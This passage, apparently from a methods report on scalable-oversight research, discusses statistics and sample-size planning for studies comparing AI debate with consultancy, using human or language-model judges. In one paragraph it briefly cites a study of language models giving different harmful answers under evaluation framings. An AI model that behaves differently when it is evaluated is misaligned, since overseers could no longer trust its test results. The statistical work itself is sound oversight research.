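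The lack of repetition weakens the check, but it also limits how much clustering by judge can inflate the standard error. Under the same assumption of pairs, even an ICC of 0.3 would give a design effect of only about 1.2 and raise the standard error of debate accuracy by 9 percent. Clustering by story could matter more, since each story had 2.87 human debates on average. The variance within stories was 0.15 in human debate, again no smaller than the overall variance. In human consultancy it was 0.19, compared with 0.20 overall.

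Omitting debaters is more serious. At most 19 people filled the 308 debater places in the 154 debates, so each person argued about 16 debates on average. Their skill affected the outcomes. In 46 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had not used the evidence well. Consultants matter at least as much, because a consultant who lies skillfully has no opponent to expose the lie. If verdicts on the same consultant's sessions had an ICC of 0.1, the design effect for consultancy accuracy would be about 1.4.

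If a debater term were added, it would be hard to separate the effect of an easy story from that of an able debater. Usually only two or three participants read each story, so the debates about it drew on the same few people. The two GPT-4 conditions avoid this problem because every session used the same language model.

### What goes wrong with few judges

With few judges, even a model with the right terms can estimate the variance between judges as zero when their accuracies do differ. The estimate is roughly the spread in the judges' observed accuracies minus the spread that chance would produce. Suppose 19 judges each take eight debates, and the judge variance is 0.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points in their true accuracies. Chance alone would give their observed accuracies a standard deviation of about 13 points. In roughly a third of such studies, the observed spread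 would be no larger than chance predicts, and the estimated variance would be exactly zero. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) confirms that zero estimates often arise in this way, especially with few groups.

Statisticians call a fit singular if it contains a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between random effects. The lme4 documentation page *Test Fitted Model for (Near) Singularity* explains that such fits are mathematically legitimate but can be a sign of an overcomplicated model with poor power, and that the standard significance tests may not be appropriate for them. If the estimated slope variance is zero, the model computes the standard error of the gap as if debate helped all judges equally, which is the assumption the model was supposed to test.

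P-values also tend to be too small even when no variance is zero. The usual test divides the coefficient by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. This treats the standard error as known exactly, but it is uncertain when it depends on only 19 judges. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, adds to the problem. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* notes that it gives biased estimates of the variance between clusters when there are few of them, and the bias is usually downward.

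One remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a *t* distribution, which has heavier tails when there are fewer degrees of freedom. With 18 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of participants, an estimate must lie 2.10 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of 1.96. If the p-value of 0.0487 came from a normal distribution, the consultancy coefficient lies 1.97 standard errors from zero, and the *t* distribution gives p = 0.064. This correction is rough because the appropriate number of degrees of freedom depends on how the sessions were divided among the judges.

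The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods estimate the degrees of freedom from the data, but they do not always work well in very small samples. In the simulations in *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes*, which included trials with only four clusters, both methods made the confidence intervals more accurate, but the intervals still contained the true effect less than 95 percent of the time. In some designs with ten or fewer clusters, the Kenward–Roger method almost eliminated false positives but greatly reduced power. Verdicts are harder to analyze than continuous measurements. *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model* (Li and Redden, 2015) compared five ways to choose the degrees of freedom for right-or-wrong outcomes, because little was known about how they perform with few clusters of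 unequal size.

Another remedy is a Bayesian prior, a distribution that describes which values of a variance are plausible before seeing the data. Chung and colleagues propose a weak prior that rules out zero. When maximum likelihood would estimate the variance as zero, their method puts the estimate about one standard error above zero. A fully Bayesian analysis averages the results over all plausible values of the variance, so uncertainty about the judges widens the interval for the gap. But 19 judges provide little information about the variance, so the choice of prior can affect the conclusion. Researchers can show how much the choice matters by reporting the gap under several priors.

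Priors on the variances do not always fix a singular fit. Bolker simulated an experiment with five treatments on four plots of land, and the full model was singular. Adding a prior on the standard deviations did not help, because the correlations between treatments were still impossible to estimate. A study that tests five protocols on a few judges could have the same problem.

*Fixed or random* (2022) recommends starting with a mixed model no matter how few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects only if the fit is singular. In a debate study, fixed effects would give each judge a separate coefficient. The analysis would still remove differences in judges' overall skill, but its conclusion would apply only to the judges who took part.

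### How many random slopes to include

Statisticians disagree about how complicated the random part of the model should be. Barr and colleagues argue for the maximal model, which includes every random intercept and slope the design allows. In a crossed debate study, that means slopes for both judges and questions.

The main evidence for maximal models, which let the treatment effect vary by participant and item, is a simulation of experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items. In the most relevant version, every participant and every item appeared under both conditions, and the treatment had no average effect, so a sound test should give a false positive 5 percent of the time. Models with only random intercepts gave one 44 percent of the time with 12 items and 50 percent with 24, while maximal models stayed close to 6 percent. Adding items made the simpler model worse because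 the extra data reduced its standard error without removing the chance differences in how participants responded to the treatment.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, replied that this protection reduces power. They simulated experiments with 50 participants and 20 items in which the treatment affected everyone equally, so random slopes were unnecessary. The maximal model detected a real effect 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the model with only random intercepts. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3 percent, below the intended 5 percent. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, added that maximal models often have far more parameters than the data can support, because the number of correlations rises quickly with the number of slopes.

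Matuschek and colleagues recommend starting with the maximal model and removing the correlations, then the slopes, stopping when a removal makes the fit significantly worse. They use a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05 for this test, to keep terms with only modest support. Barr and colleagues had already objected to this kind of selection because a small study may fail to detect real slopes, and a researcher who can choose among many procedures may choose the one that gives the desired result. Some common habits are worse than either approach. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists removing slopes at random until the software finds a solution, and ignoring the software's warnings.

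The two simulations disagree partly because they assume different amounts of variation in the slopes. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances from the same range as the residual variance, so participants often differed widely in their response to the treatment. Matuschek and colleagues capped the standard deviation of the slopes at 40 percent of the residual standard deviation. Debate studies are probably closer to Matuschek and colleagues' simulation. A single verdict at 80 percent accuracy has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and the slope standard deviations assumed earlier for Khan and colleagues' study were 10 points for judges and 20 for questions.

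Even slopes of that size are too large to ignore. With those values, the true standard error of the gap was 5.0 points, while an analysis that ignored the slopes would give about 3.4. If debate had no average advantage, such an analysis would produce a significant difference about 18 percent of the time. With slopes half as large, the false positive rate would be about 9 percent, nearly twice the intended rate.

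There is therefore a strong case for including both slopes in the main comparison of a debate study. The objection about too many parameters is weak when there are only two protocols, since each set of clusters adds one slope variance and one correlation. If the software cannot fit the full model, researchers can remove the correlations first. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, models without correlations had the same false-positive rate as maximal models in likelihood-ratio tests. A researcher who also has to drop a slope can report the gap under both models, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

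## Cluster-robust errors, the cluster bootstrap and randomisation tests

A mixed-effects model depends on assumptions about how judges and questions vary, and data from 20 judges are barely enough to test them. Several simpler methods avoid such a model by treating the judge, rather than the verdict, as the unit of analysis. Some work with as few as six judges, while others need several dozen.

### One gap per judge

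If every judge works under both protocols, a researcher can reduce each judge's verdicts to one number.

1. For each judge, subtract accuracy in consultancy from accuracy in debate.
2. Average these gaps over the *J* judges.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by √*J* to get the standard error.
4. Divide the average gap by its standard error and compare the result with a *t* distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom.

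Suppose that six judges each take 25 debates and 25 consultancies:

| Judge | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| B | 22 | 17 | 20 |
| C | 23 | 19 | 16 |
| D | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| E | 22 | 20 | 8 |
| F | 20 | 21 | −4 |

The average gap is 12 points and the standard deviation is 10.1, so the standard error is 10.1/√6 ≈ 4.1. With five degrees of freedom, the *t* statistic of 2.9 gives p = 0.034, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23 points.

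A test that treated all 300 verdicts as independent would give a similar standard error, 4.4 points, but a p-value of 0.006. The standard errors are similar because the six gaps vary about as much as they would by chance alone. The p-values differ because six gaps give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary in general, and the *t* distribution allows for that.

Averaging by judge gives every judge equal weight, so it wastes information when some judges have far more verdicts than others. It also treats the questions as fixed, so the result applies to new judges but only on the same questions. If those questions happen to suit debate, all the judges' gaps rise together and the spread between judges stays the same. Averaging by question instead gives one gap per question, and the result applies to new questions but only with the same judges.

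### The sign-flip test

The *t*-test assumes that the gaps follow a roughly normal distribution, which nobody can check with six judges. A sign-flip test instead assumes that the gaps are symmetric around zero if the protocol makes no difference, so each judge's gap is as likely to be negative as positive.

1. Compute the average gap.
2. List every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the *J* gaps. There are 2^*J* of them.
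3. Compute the average gap for each assignment.
4. The two-sided p-value is the share of assignments whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

With six judges, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs. In the example, only the observed assignment and the one in which judge F's gap is also positive give an average of 12 or more. Reversing every sign in these two gives averages of −12 or less, so p = 4/64 = 0.0625. The result is not significant at the 5 percent level, although it was under the *t*-test.

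The observed assignment and its mirror image always count towards the p-value, so it cannot be smaller than 2/2^*J*. With five judges the minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625, so no result, however large, can reach 0.05. With six it is 2/64 = 0.031, which requires all six gaps to have the same sign. With seven, one small gap can be in the wrong direction and the p-value can still be as low as 4/128 = 0.031. With the 19 or 21 people in the main debate studies, the minimum is far below any usual threshold.

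Researchers can guarantee the symmetry by dividing each judge's questions into two sets and tossing a coin to decide which set that judge sees with debate. If the protocol has no effect on any verdict, the coin alone determines the sign of the judge's gap. The guarantee fails if several judges follow the same schedule, because a hard set of questions then moves all their gaps in the same direction.

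### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors, which are common in economics, correct the standard error of the estimated gap without changing the estimate. They allow verdicts from the same judge to be correlated in any way, and they work even if judges give different numbers of verdicts.

1. Subtract the overall accuracy in debate from each debate verdict, and the overall accuracy in consultancy from each consultancy verdict. The results are called residuals.
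2. For each judge, add up the debate residuals and divide by the total number of debates in the study. Do the same for consultancy and subtract.
3. Square the judges' totals, add them and take the square root.

Adding before squaring is what accounts for the clustering. Independent errors by the same judge tend to cancel in the sum, while errors that go together accumulate. When all judges have the same number of verdicts under each protocol, the formula reduces to

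$$SE_{cluster} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\sum_j (g_j - \bar g)^2},$$

where *g*ⱼ is judge *j*'s gap and *ḡ* is the average. For the six judges it gives √512/6 ≈ 3.8 points, compared with 4.1 in the *t*-test. A normal distribution then gives p = 0.0015, less than a twentieth of the *t*-test's value from the same six gaps.

### The cluster bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap imitates the repetition of a study by drawing a new dataset from the observed one. The cluster bootstrap draws whole judges.

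1. Draw *J* judges at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the verdicts of each judge drawn, once for every time that judge was drawn.
3. Compute the accuracy gap in the new dataset.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and their middle 95 percent is a confidence interval.

Resampling whole clusters preserves any dependence within them, including kinds the researcher hasn't thought of. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had language models accept or reject research proposals in 200 batches, each a single prompt containing 30 proposals. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6 percent of those just after an acceptance. The researchers resampled whole batches to get a confidence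 interval for this difference without assuming that ratings within a batch were independent. Human judges may similarly become more suspicious just after being fooled, and resampling whole judges allows for that.

The bootstrap standard error for the six judges is again 3.8 points, and the interval runs from about 4 to 19. The *t*-test's interval, 1 to 23, is over a third wider.

### Why few clusters make the errors too small

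Cluster-robust errors and the cluster bootstrap both measure how far the six gaps spread around their own average. The gaps lie closer to that average than to the true one because it is calculated from them. The *t*-test corrects for this by dividing the sum of squares by *J* − 1, whereas the other two methods in effect divide by *J*. With six judges, the variance estimates from those two methods are on average five-sixths of the true variance.

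The larger problem, which also affects mixed-effects models, is that the standard error is itself uncertain. If the six judges happen to be unusually alike, the standard error is too small and an ordinary gap looks significant. To allow for this, a *t* test with five degrees of freedom requires an estimate at least 2.57 standard errors from zero for significance at the two-sided 5% level.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, used simulations to measure how often tests on clustered data reject a true hypothesis. They generated 1,000 datasets for each number of clusters, with 30 observations per cluster. A sound test would reject the hypothesis 5 percent of the time.

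| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat observations as independent | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust errors, normal distribution | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Cluster bootstrap standard error | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The top row overstates the danger for most debate studies. In these simulations the explanatory variable was itself clustered, as it would be if some judges saw mostly debates and others mostly consultancies, and the intraclass correlation of the errors was 0.5. Cameron and colleagues also tried a version where the explanatory variable was unrelated to the clusters, which is closer to a study where every judge sees both protocols equally often. With ten clusters, treating observations as independent gave 5.4 percent false positives and cluster-robust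 errors gave 10.3 percent. Clustering caused little problem in this version, so the correction only added false positives. In a real study judges probably differ in how much debate helps them, so ignoring the clusters is not safe either.

Replacing the normal distribution with a *t* distribution reduces the excess false positives but does not eliminate them. In the main simulation with ten clusters, the false-positive rate fell from about 13 to 8 percent. Unequal cluster sizes increase the rate. When half of the ten clusters had 10 observations and half had 50, it was 18 percent with a normal distribution. Economists usually start to worry between 20 and 50 clusters, and Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. In all the crossed debate studies, the number of judges is at or below the lower end of that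 range.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every judge in every simulated dataset and changes the verdicts instead.

1. Compute the accuracy gap and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
2. Assume that the protocol makes no difference, so that the best prediction for every verdict is the overall accuracy, and compute the residuals from that prediction.
3. Toss a coin for each judge. On heads, keep all of that judge's residuals; on tails, reverse the sign of all of them. Add them back to the prediction.
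4. Compute the ratio from step 1 in the new data.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of ratios at least as far from zero as the original.

The method compares ratios of the gap to its standard error rather than gaps alone, so it calculates a standard error for each simulated dataset. That standard error is also small when the simulated judges happen to be alike. The threshold therefore accounts for how often an overly small standard error produces a large ratio in the simulations.

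In the invented study, reversing a judge's residuals reverses the judge's gap. The wild cluster bootstrap is therefore equivalent to the sign-flip test, with the same p-value of 0.0625 and the same minimum of 2/2^*J*. Unlike the sign-flip test, it can adjust for other variables, such as a judge's experience, and handle judges who each saw only one protocol. It becomes unreliable if very few judges saw one of the protocols. The altered verdicts are no longer zeros and ones, so the method suits a comparison of percentages better than a model of log odds.

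Keeping every judge also prevents a failure of the ordinary cluster bootstrap. If three judges see only debates and three see only consultancies, about 3 percent of resamples contain just one protocol, so the gap between protocols can't be calculated. Cameron and colleagues found a related problem with wage data from six US states. Some resamples contained only one state with the policy under study, or only one without it, and the test based on the bootstrap standard error rejected a true hypothesis 0.1 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. The wild cluster bootstrap rejected it 6.7 percent of the time.

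Rare outcomes can have a similar effect. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared how language models behaved on 20 items under different framings. For harmful answers, the standard test gave p = 0.025, but a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave p = 0.18. The estimate kept its sign in 99.5 percent of resamples, but a few resamples had so little variation in harmful answers that their standard errors were unstable. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main result, but that figure is also doubtful because it relies on a large-sample approximation with only 20 clusters. A sign-flip test on one difference per item would have avoided both problems.

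### Resampling judges and questions together

All the methods so far protect against one kind of clustering. In a crossed study, researchers can compute the variance of the gap three times: clustered by judge, clustered by question, and with every verdict independent. The two-way variance is

$$V_{two\text{-}way} = V_{judge} + V_{question} - V_{independent}.$$

The subtraction removes the double count of sampling noise that makes Clark's min*F*′ conservative. For the study by Khan and colleagues, the values assumed earlier give a variance of 16.4 + 20.1 − 11.6 = 24.9 and a standard error of √24.9 ≈ 5.0 points, as before. With few judges or questions, the variance estimate is often too low and can be negative.

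A two-way bootstrap is also possible. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyzed this procedure:

1. Arrange the verdicts in a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each question.
2. Draw judges with replacement, and separately draw questions with replacement.
3. Keep the verdicts where a drawn row meets a drawn column. If a judge was drawn twice and a question three times, their verdict appears six times.
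4. Compute the gap, and repeat.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap of crossed data can be exact. Owen showed that this one overestimates the variance by about twice the variance that an ordinary bootstrap of single verdicts would give. The excess comes from multiplying the judge and question counts in step 3. The number of times a judge is drawn has a mean of 1 and a mean square of about 2, and so does the number of times a question is drawn. Their product has a mean of 1 and a mean square of about 4, so its variance is about 3, compared with about 1 when verdicts are drawn singly. The bootstrap therefore counts the noise in single verdicts about three times instead of once.

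Owen calls the result mildly conservative, which is true of his example, a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings in which an average rating shared its film with about 56,000 others. Differences between films and between customers accounted for most of the uncertainty, so tripling the remaining noise barely changed the total. In the study by Khan and colleagues, each question had about five verdicts per protocol, and noise in single verdicts makes up nearly half of the assumed variance. The pigeonhole variance would be about 24.9 + 2 × 11.6 = 48.1, which raises the standard error from 5.0 to 6.9. For a gap of 10 points, the interval would run from −4 to 24 instead of 0 to 20.

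Owen notes that a researcher can run both bootstraps and subtract twice the ordinary variance, though the resulting estimate may be negative. A study of this size would need that correction. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) applies the uncorrected version to experiments in which people respond to a small set of items, which is the closest match to judges answering questions. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the method to more than two kinds of cluster. Adding debaters as a third kind would, by the same arithmetic, count the noise in single verdicts seven times and make the method useless for a study with a few hundred debates.

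### Advice from AI evaluation

For tests of language models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a sample from a larger population, using cluster-robust standard errors when questions come in groups, and reporting the number of clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller's clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises analyzing the difference on each question, because difficulty that affects both models then cancels out.

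This last advice applies directly to debate and consultancy. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the intraclass correlation should also be calculated from the paired differences. It compared adjacent models in a ranking of ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions across 14 subjects. After correction for clustering by subject, five or six of the nine adjacent pairs were too close to separate. With about 860 questions per subject, an intraclass correlation of only 0.001 gives a design effect of nearly 1.9.

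Miller's normal approximation does not carry over to studies with few judges, because the tests he discusses have hundreds of clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. They found that intervals based on the central limit theorem, the usual justification for the normal approximation, were too narrow. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly, as did cluster-robust intervals in small samples.

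Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a single accuracy figure, and either is useful for describing an individual judge. If a judge is right in all 18 debates, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 82 to 100 percent. For clustered questions, only their Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size. But the cluster-robust intervals they tested used the normal distribution, and they did not try the wild cluster bootstrap. Their simulations also included accuracies close to 0 and 100 percent, where the normal approximation is least accurate, whereas judges in debate studies mostly score between 70 and 90 percent. Their Bayesian model handles only one kind of cluster, so a crossed study would need a larger model.

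The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) did the same for conversations between pairs of models, which made its intervals about 1.5 times wider. That comparison had only five pairings, so even the wider intervals may be too narrow. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues instead favor explicit statistical models, including mixed-effects models.

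Human studies differ from all of these because the judges are also a sample. People also cannot reduce noise by answering the same question repeatedly, as a language model can. The choice of cluster determines what a result generalises to. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resampled repeated runs of one model as if they were participants, and states that its intervals do not cover variation across people or across models. Similarly, a bootstrap over judges leaves out variation across questions, and a bootstrap over topics, like the one Carro and colleagues used, is reliable only if there are enough topics.

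For a study with about 20 judges and 50 questions, a reasonable choice is a mixed-effects model with random slopes for both judges and questions, supported by sign-flip tests on the gaps between protocols, by judge and by question. The numbers below are rough guides for designs in which each judge and question appears about equally often under both protocols.

| Method | Judges needed | Questions needed | Applies to |
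|---|---|---|---|
| *t*-test on judges' gaps | About 6 or more, with no extreme gaps | Any number | New judges, same questions |
| Sign-flip test on judges' gaps | At least 6, preferably 8 | Any number | New judges if gaps are symmetric, same questions |
| Wild cluster bootstrap by judge | At least 6, preferably 10 | Any number | New judges, same questions |
| Cluster-robust errors or cluster bootstrap by judge | About 50, or 30 with a *t* distribution | Any number | New judges, same questions |
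| Any of these methods by question | Any number | The number given above for judges | Same judges, new questions |
| Two-way cluster-robust errors | About 30 to 50 | About 30 to 50 | New judges, new questions |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | Dozens, each with many verdicts | Dozens, each with many verdicts | New judges, new questions |

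## How many judges and questions a plausible accuracy gap requires

A sound analysis cannot make up for too few judges or questions. Before collecting any verdicts, researchers can calculate how many of each they need. These numbers depend on the size of the true accuracy gap, the accuracies themselves, and how much the gap varies between judges and between questions.

### Choosing a gap to plan for

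Published studies with human judges usually find that judges are about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues found 84 percent accuracy with debate and 74 percent with consultancy when using human experts, Khan and colleagues found 88 and 78 percent, and Carro and colleagues found 58 and 49 percent. Planning a study around the full 10-point gap is optimistic, partly because statistically significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect.

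Faulty questions also limit the gap. Michael and colleagues estimated an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5 percent, based on debaters rating the answer key fully ambiguous 10 percent of the time and wrong 3 percent of the time. Consultancy reached 74 percent accuracy, so no protocol could beat it by more than 18.5 points on these questions. A new form of debate could beat ordinary debate, which reached 84 percent, by at most 8.5 points.

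Ambiguous questions also shrink the gap. Suppose a tenth of the questions are ambiguous and judges score 50 percent on them under either protocol. If overall accuracy is 84 percent under one protocol and 74 percent under the other, accuracy on the unambiguous questions is about 88 and 77 percent. Removing the ambiguous questions before the study would cut the number of verdicts needed by more than a quarter.

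The choice of baseline affects the accuracy gap even more. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60 percent of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88 percent when the consultant argued for the right one. If consultants argued for the right answer 80 percent of the time and these two accuracies stayed the same, consultancy accuracy would be 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 60 ≈ 82 percent. Debate's advantage would shrink from 10 points to less than 2.

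*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used language models as judges and compared debate with a baseline in which a single model argues for its own answer. Debate raised the judges' macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. It made no difference for the other two. A large gap over a stronger baseline like this one is therefore possible, but a planner can't count on it.

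Researchers can also plan a study around the smallest accuracy gap that would change a decision. Debate might be worth adopting for an advantage of 5 percentage points or less, because adding a second AI debater costs little and the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran were only 68 percent as long as the consultancies.

### The sample-size formula

For two protocols with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent verdicts needed under each is

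$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 provides 80 percent power, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20 percent of the time. For 84 against 74 percent,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1344 + 0.1924)}{0.10^2} \approx 256.$$

Halving the accuracy gap roughly quadruples the required sample, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the gap. The last column below assumes that clustering multiplies the variance of the gap by 1.5.

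| True accuracies | Gap in points | Verdicts per protocol if independent | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 69% | 15 | 120 | 180 |
| 84% and 74% | 10 | 256 | 385 |
| 84% and 79% | 5 | 940 | 1,410 |
| 84% and 81% | 3 | 2,510 | 3,770 |

Some comparisons need far fewer verdicts. About 35 independent verdicts per condition would be enough to detect the difference Khan and colleagues found between debate (88 percent accuracy) and no help (60 percent).

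The same formula gives the minimum detectable gap for an existing study, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. If verdicts are independent, the minimum is about 15 points for the 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies of Michael and colleagues. It is about 21 points for the 92 debates and 80 consultancies of Carro and colleagues, again with independent verdicts, partly because verdicts are noisiest when accuracy is near 50 percent. For either version of the protocols tested by Khan and colleagues, it is between 9 and 10 points with independent verdicts and about 14 with the clustering assumed earlier.

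### Why a "medium" effect is too large

Sample-size software often asks for a standardized effect instead of a gap in points. One such measure is Cohen's *f*, the standard deviation of the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. By convention, 0.25 is a medium effect, and Carro and colleagues used that value when they planned their study. For two groups of equal size with average accuracy *p*,

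$$f = \frac{p_1-p_2}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For two equal groups, Cohen's *f* is half the accuracy gap divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average accuracy. A medium effect (*f* = 0.25) is therefore a gap of 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50 percent and 20 points when it is near 80 percent. No human study has found debate to be that much better than consultancy. Accuracies of 84 percent with debate and 74 percent with consultancy correspond to an *f* of only 0.12.

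A researcher who plans a two-protocol comparison with *f* = 0.25 will collect about 64 verdicts per protocol. If the true accuracies are 84 and 74 percent, the study will have only 29 percent power. The researcher can avoid this mistake by entering the expected accuracies directly into the power calculation.

### Adding judges, questions or verdicts

The next table uses the variance formula for the gap instead of a design effect, because the design effect grows with the number of verdicts per judge. It covers true gaps of 10 and 5 points, with debate accuracy at 84 percent, and again assumes that the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across judges and 20 points across questions.

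| Judges | Questions | Verdicts per judge | Power for a 10-point gap | Power for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 24 | 49% | 17% |
| 20 | 50 | 48 | 61% | 21% |
| 40 | 50 | 24 | 67% | 23% |
| 20 | 100 | 24 | 56% | 19% |
| 20 | 240 | 24 | 60% | 21% |
| 40 | 100 | 24 | 78% | 29% |
| 40 | 100 | 48 | 89% | 36% |
| Unlimited | 50 | Any number | 94% | 42% |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 99% | 61% |

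Doubling the number of judges raises power more than doubling the verdicts from the same judges, although both add 480 verdicts. Spreading the original 480 verdicts over 240 questions raises power from 49 to 60 percent. Each question then receives one debate verdict and one consultancy verdict, from different judges.

The last two rows show a limit that Westfall, Kenny and Judd described in 2014 in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*. With a fixed number of questions, adding judges raises power only up to a ceiling below 100 percent. More judges shrink the judges' contribution to the variance towards zero, but they don't change the chance that these particular questions suit one protocol. A study with 50 questions would miss a true 5-point gap more than half the time, even with unlimited judges. Under these assumptions,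 80 percent power for that gap requires at least 126 questions, and at least 32 judges however many questions there are.

These figures use a normal distribution, so they are slightly too high for studies with 20 judges. They also depend heavily on the assumed variation. If both standard deviations were half as large, the power in the first row would be 68 percent instead of 49.

### One protocol per judge or both

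Suppose judges' skill has a standard deviation of 9 points under each protocol. A study with 40 judges, 100 questions and 24 verdicts per judge has 78 percent power to detect a 10-point accuracy gap if every judge sees both protocols, because differences in skill then cancel out. Power falls to 63 percent if half the judges see only debate and half see only consultancy. Returning to 78 percent power would take about 64 judges.

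The disadvantage of having each judge use both protocols is that experience with one may change how they judge the other. After a debate in which an opponent exposes a misleading quotation, a judge may question the next consultant more sharply. Michael and colleagues encouraged this kind of learning because they wanted to measure how well debate works when everyone is skilled at it. They revealed the correct answers and held meetings where participants exchanged advice, such as asking a consultant to expand a particular quotation. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after the initial training to keep judges' skill stable.

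Mixing the protocols in a random or rotating order prevents general improvement from favoring whichever comes later, but it doesn't remove a carry-over that runs in only one direction. If experience of debate raises later consultancy accuracy by 4 points and consultancy has no effect on later debates, the measured gap will be too small by nearly 4 points when the sessions alternate. If each judge instead completes one protocol before starting the other, and half start with debate, the gap will be too small by 2 points. Researchers can check for this error by comparing judges on their first protocol alone, which carry-over cannot affect.

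Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single session, which removes clustering by judge but requires a new person for every verdict. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and dropping others to balance prior beliefs. At that rate, 256 usable verdicts under each of two protocols would take about 700 recruits.

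In either design, the rule of one question per story means that no judge can answer the same question under both protocols, so a question's difficulty cancels out of the comparison only if different judges answer it under each protocol. The rule also limits each judge's verdicts to the number of stories available, and judges who take part in a pilot cannot reuse its stories in the main study. Using human debaters reduces the supply further, because anyone who has read a story to debate it cannot judge it.

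### Simulating the study in advance

The formulas assume equal numbers of verdicts and a simple comparison of percentages, but a simulation can use the planned schedule and analysis. The steps below use the mixed-effects model introduced earlier.

1. Choose the accuracy in debate, the gap, and the variances of the random effects for judges and questions.
2. Draw a random skill and a random slope for each judge, and a random difficulty and slope for each question.
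3. Write out the schedule, including which judge sees which question under which protocol. Leave out some verdicts to represent dropouts.
4. For each planned verdict, add up the terms to get the log odds, convert them to a probability, and draw a right or wrong answer with that probability.
5. Fit the planned model to the simulated verdicts and record whether the protocol effect is significant.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

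The starting values come from the model that Michael and colleagues fitted, which has an intercept of 1.8, a consultancy effect of −0.7, a judge variance of 0.2 and a slope variance of 0.3. For example, a judge might have a skill of 0.3 and a slope of −0.4, and a question might have a difficulty term of −0.5 and a slope of −0.2. In debate, the log odds are 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, which gives an 83 percent chance of a correct verdict. In consultancy, they are 1.6 − 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3, which gives 57 percent. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and marks the consultancy verdict correct if the number is below 0.57.

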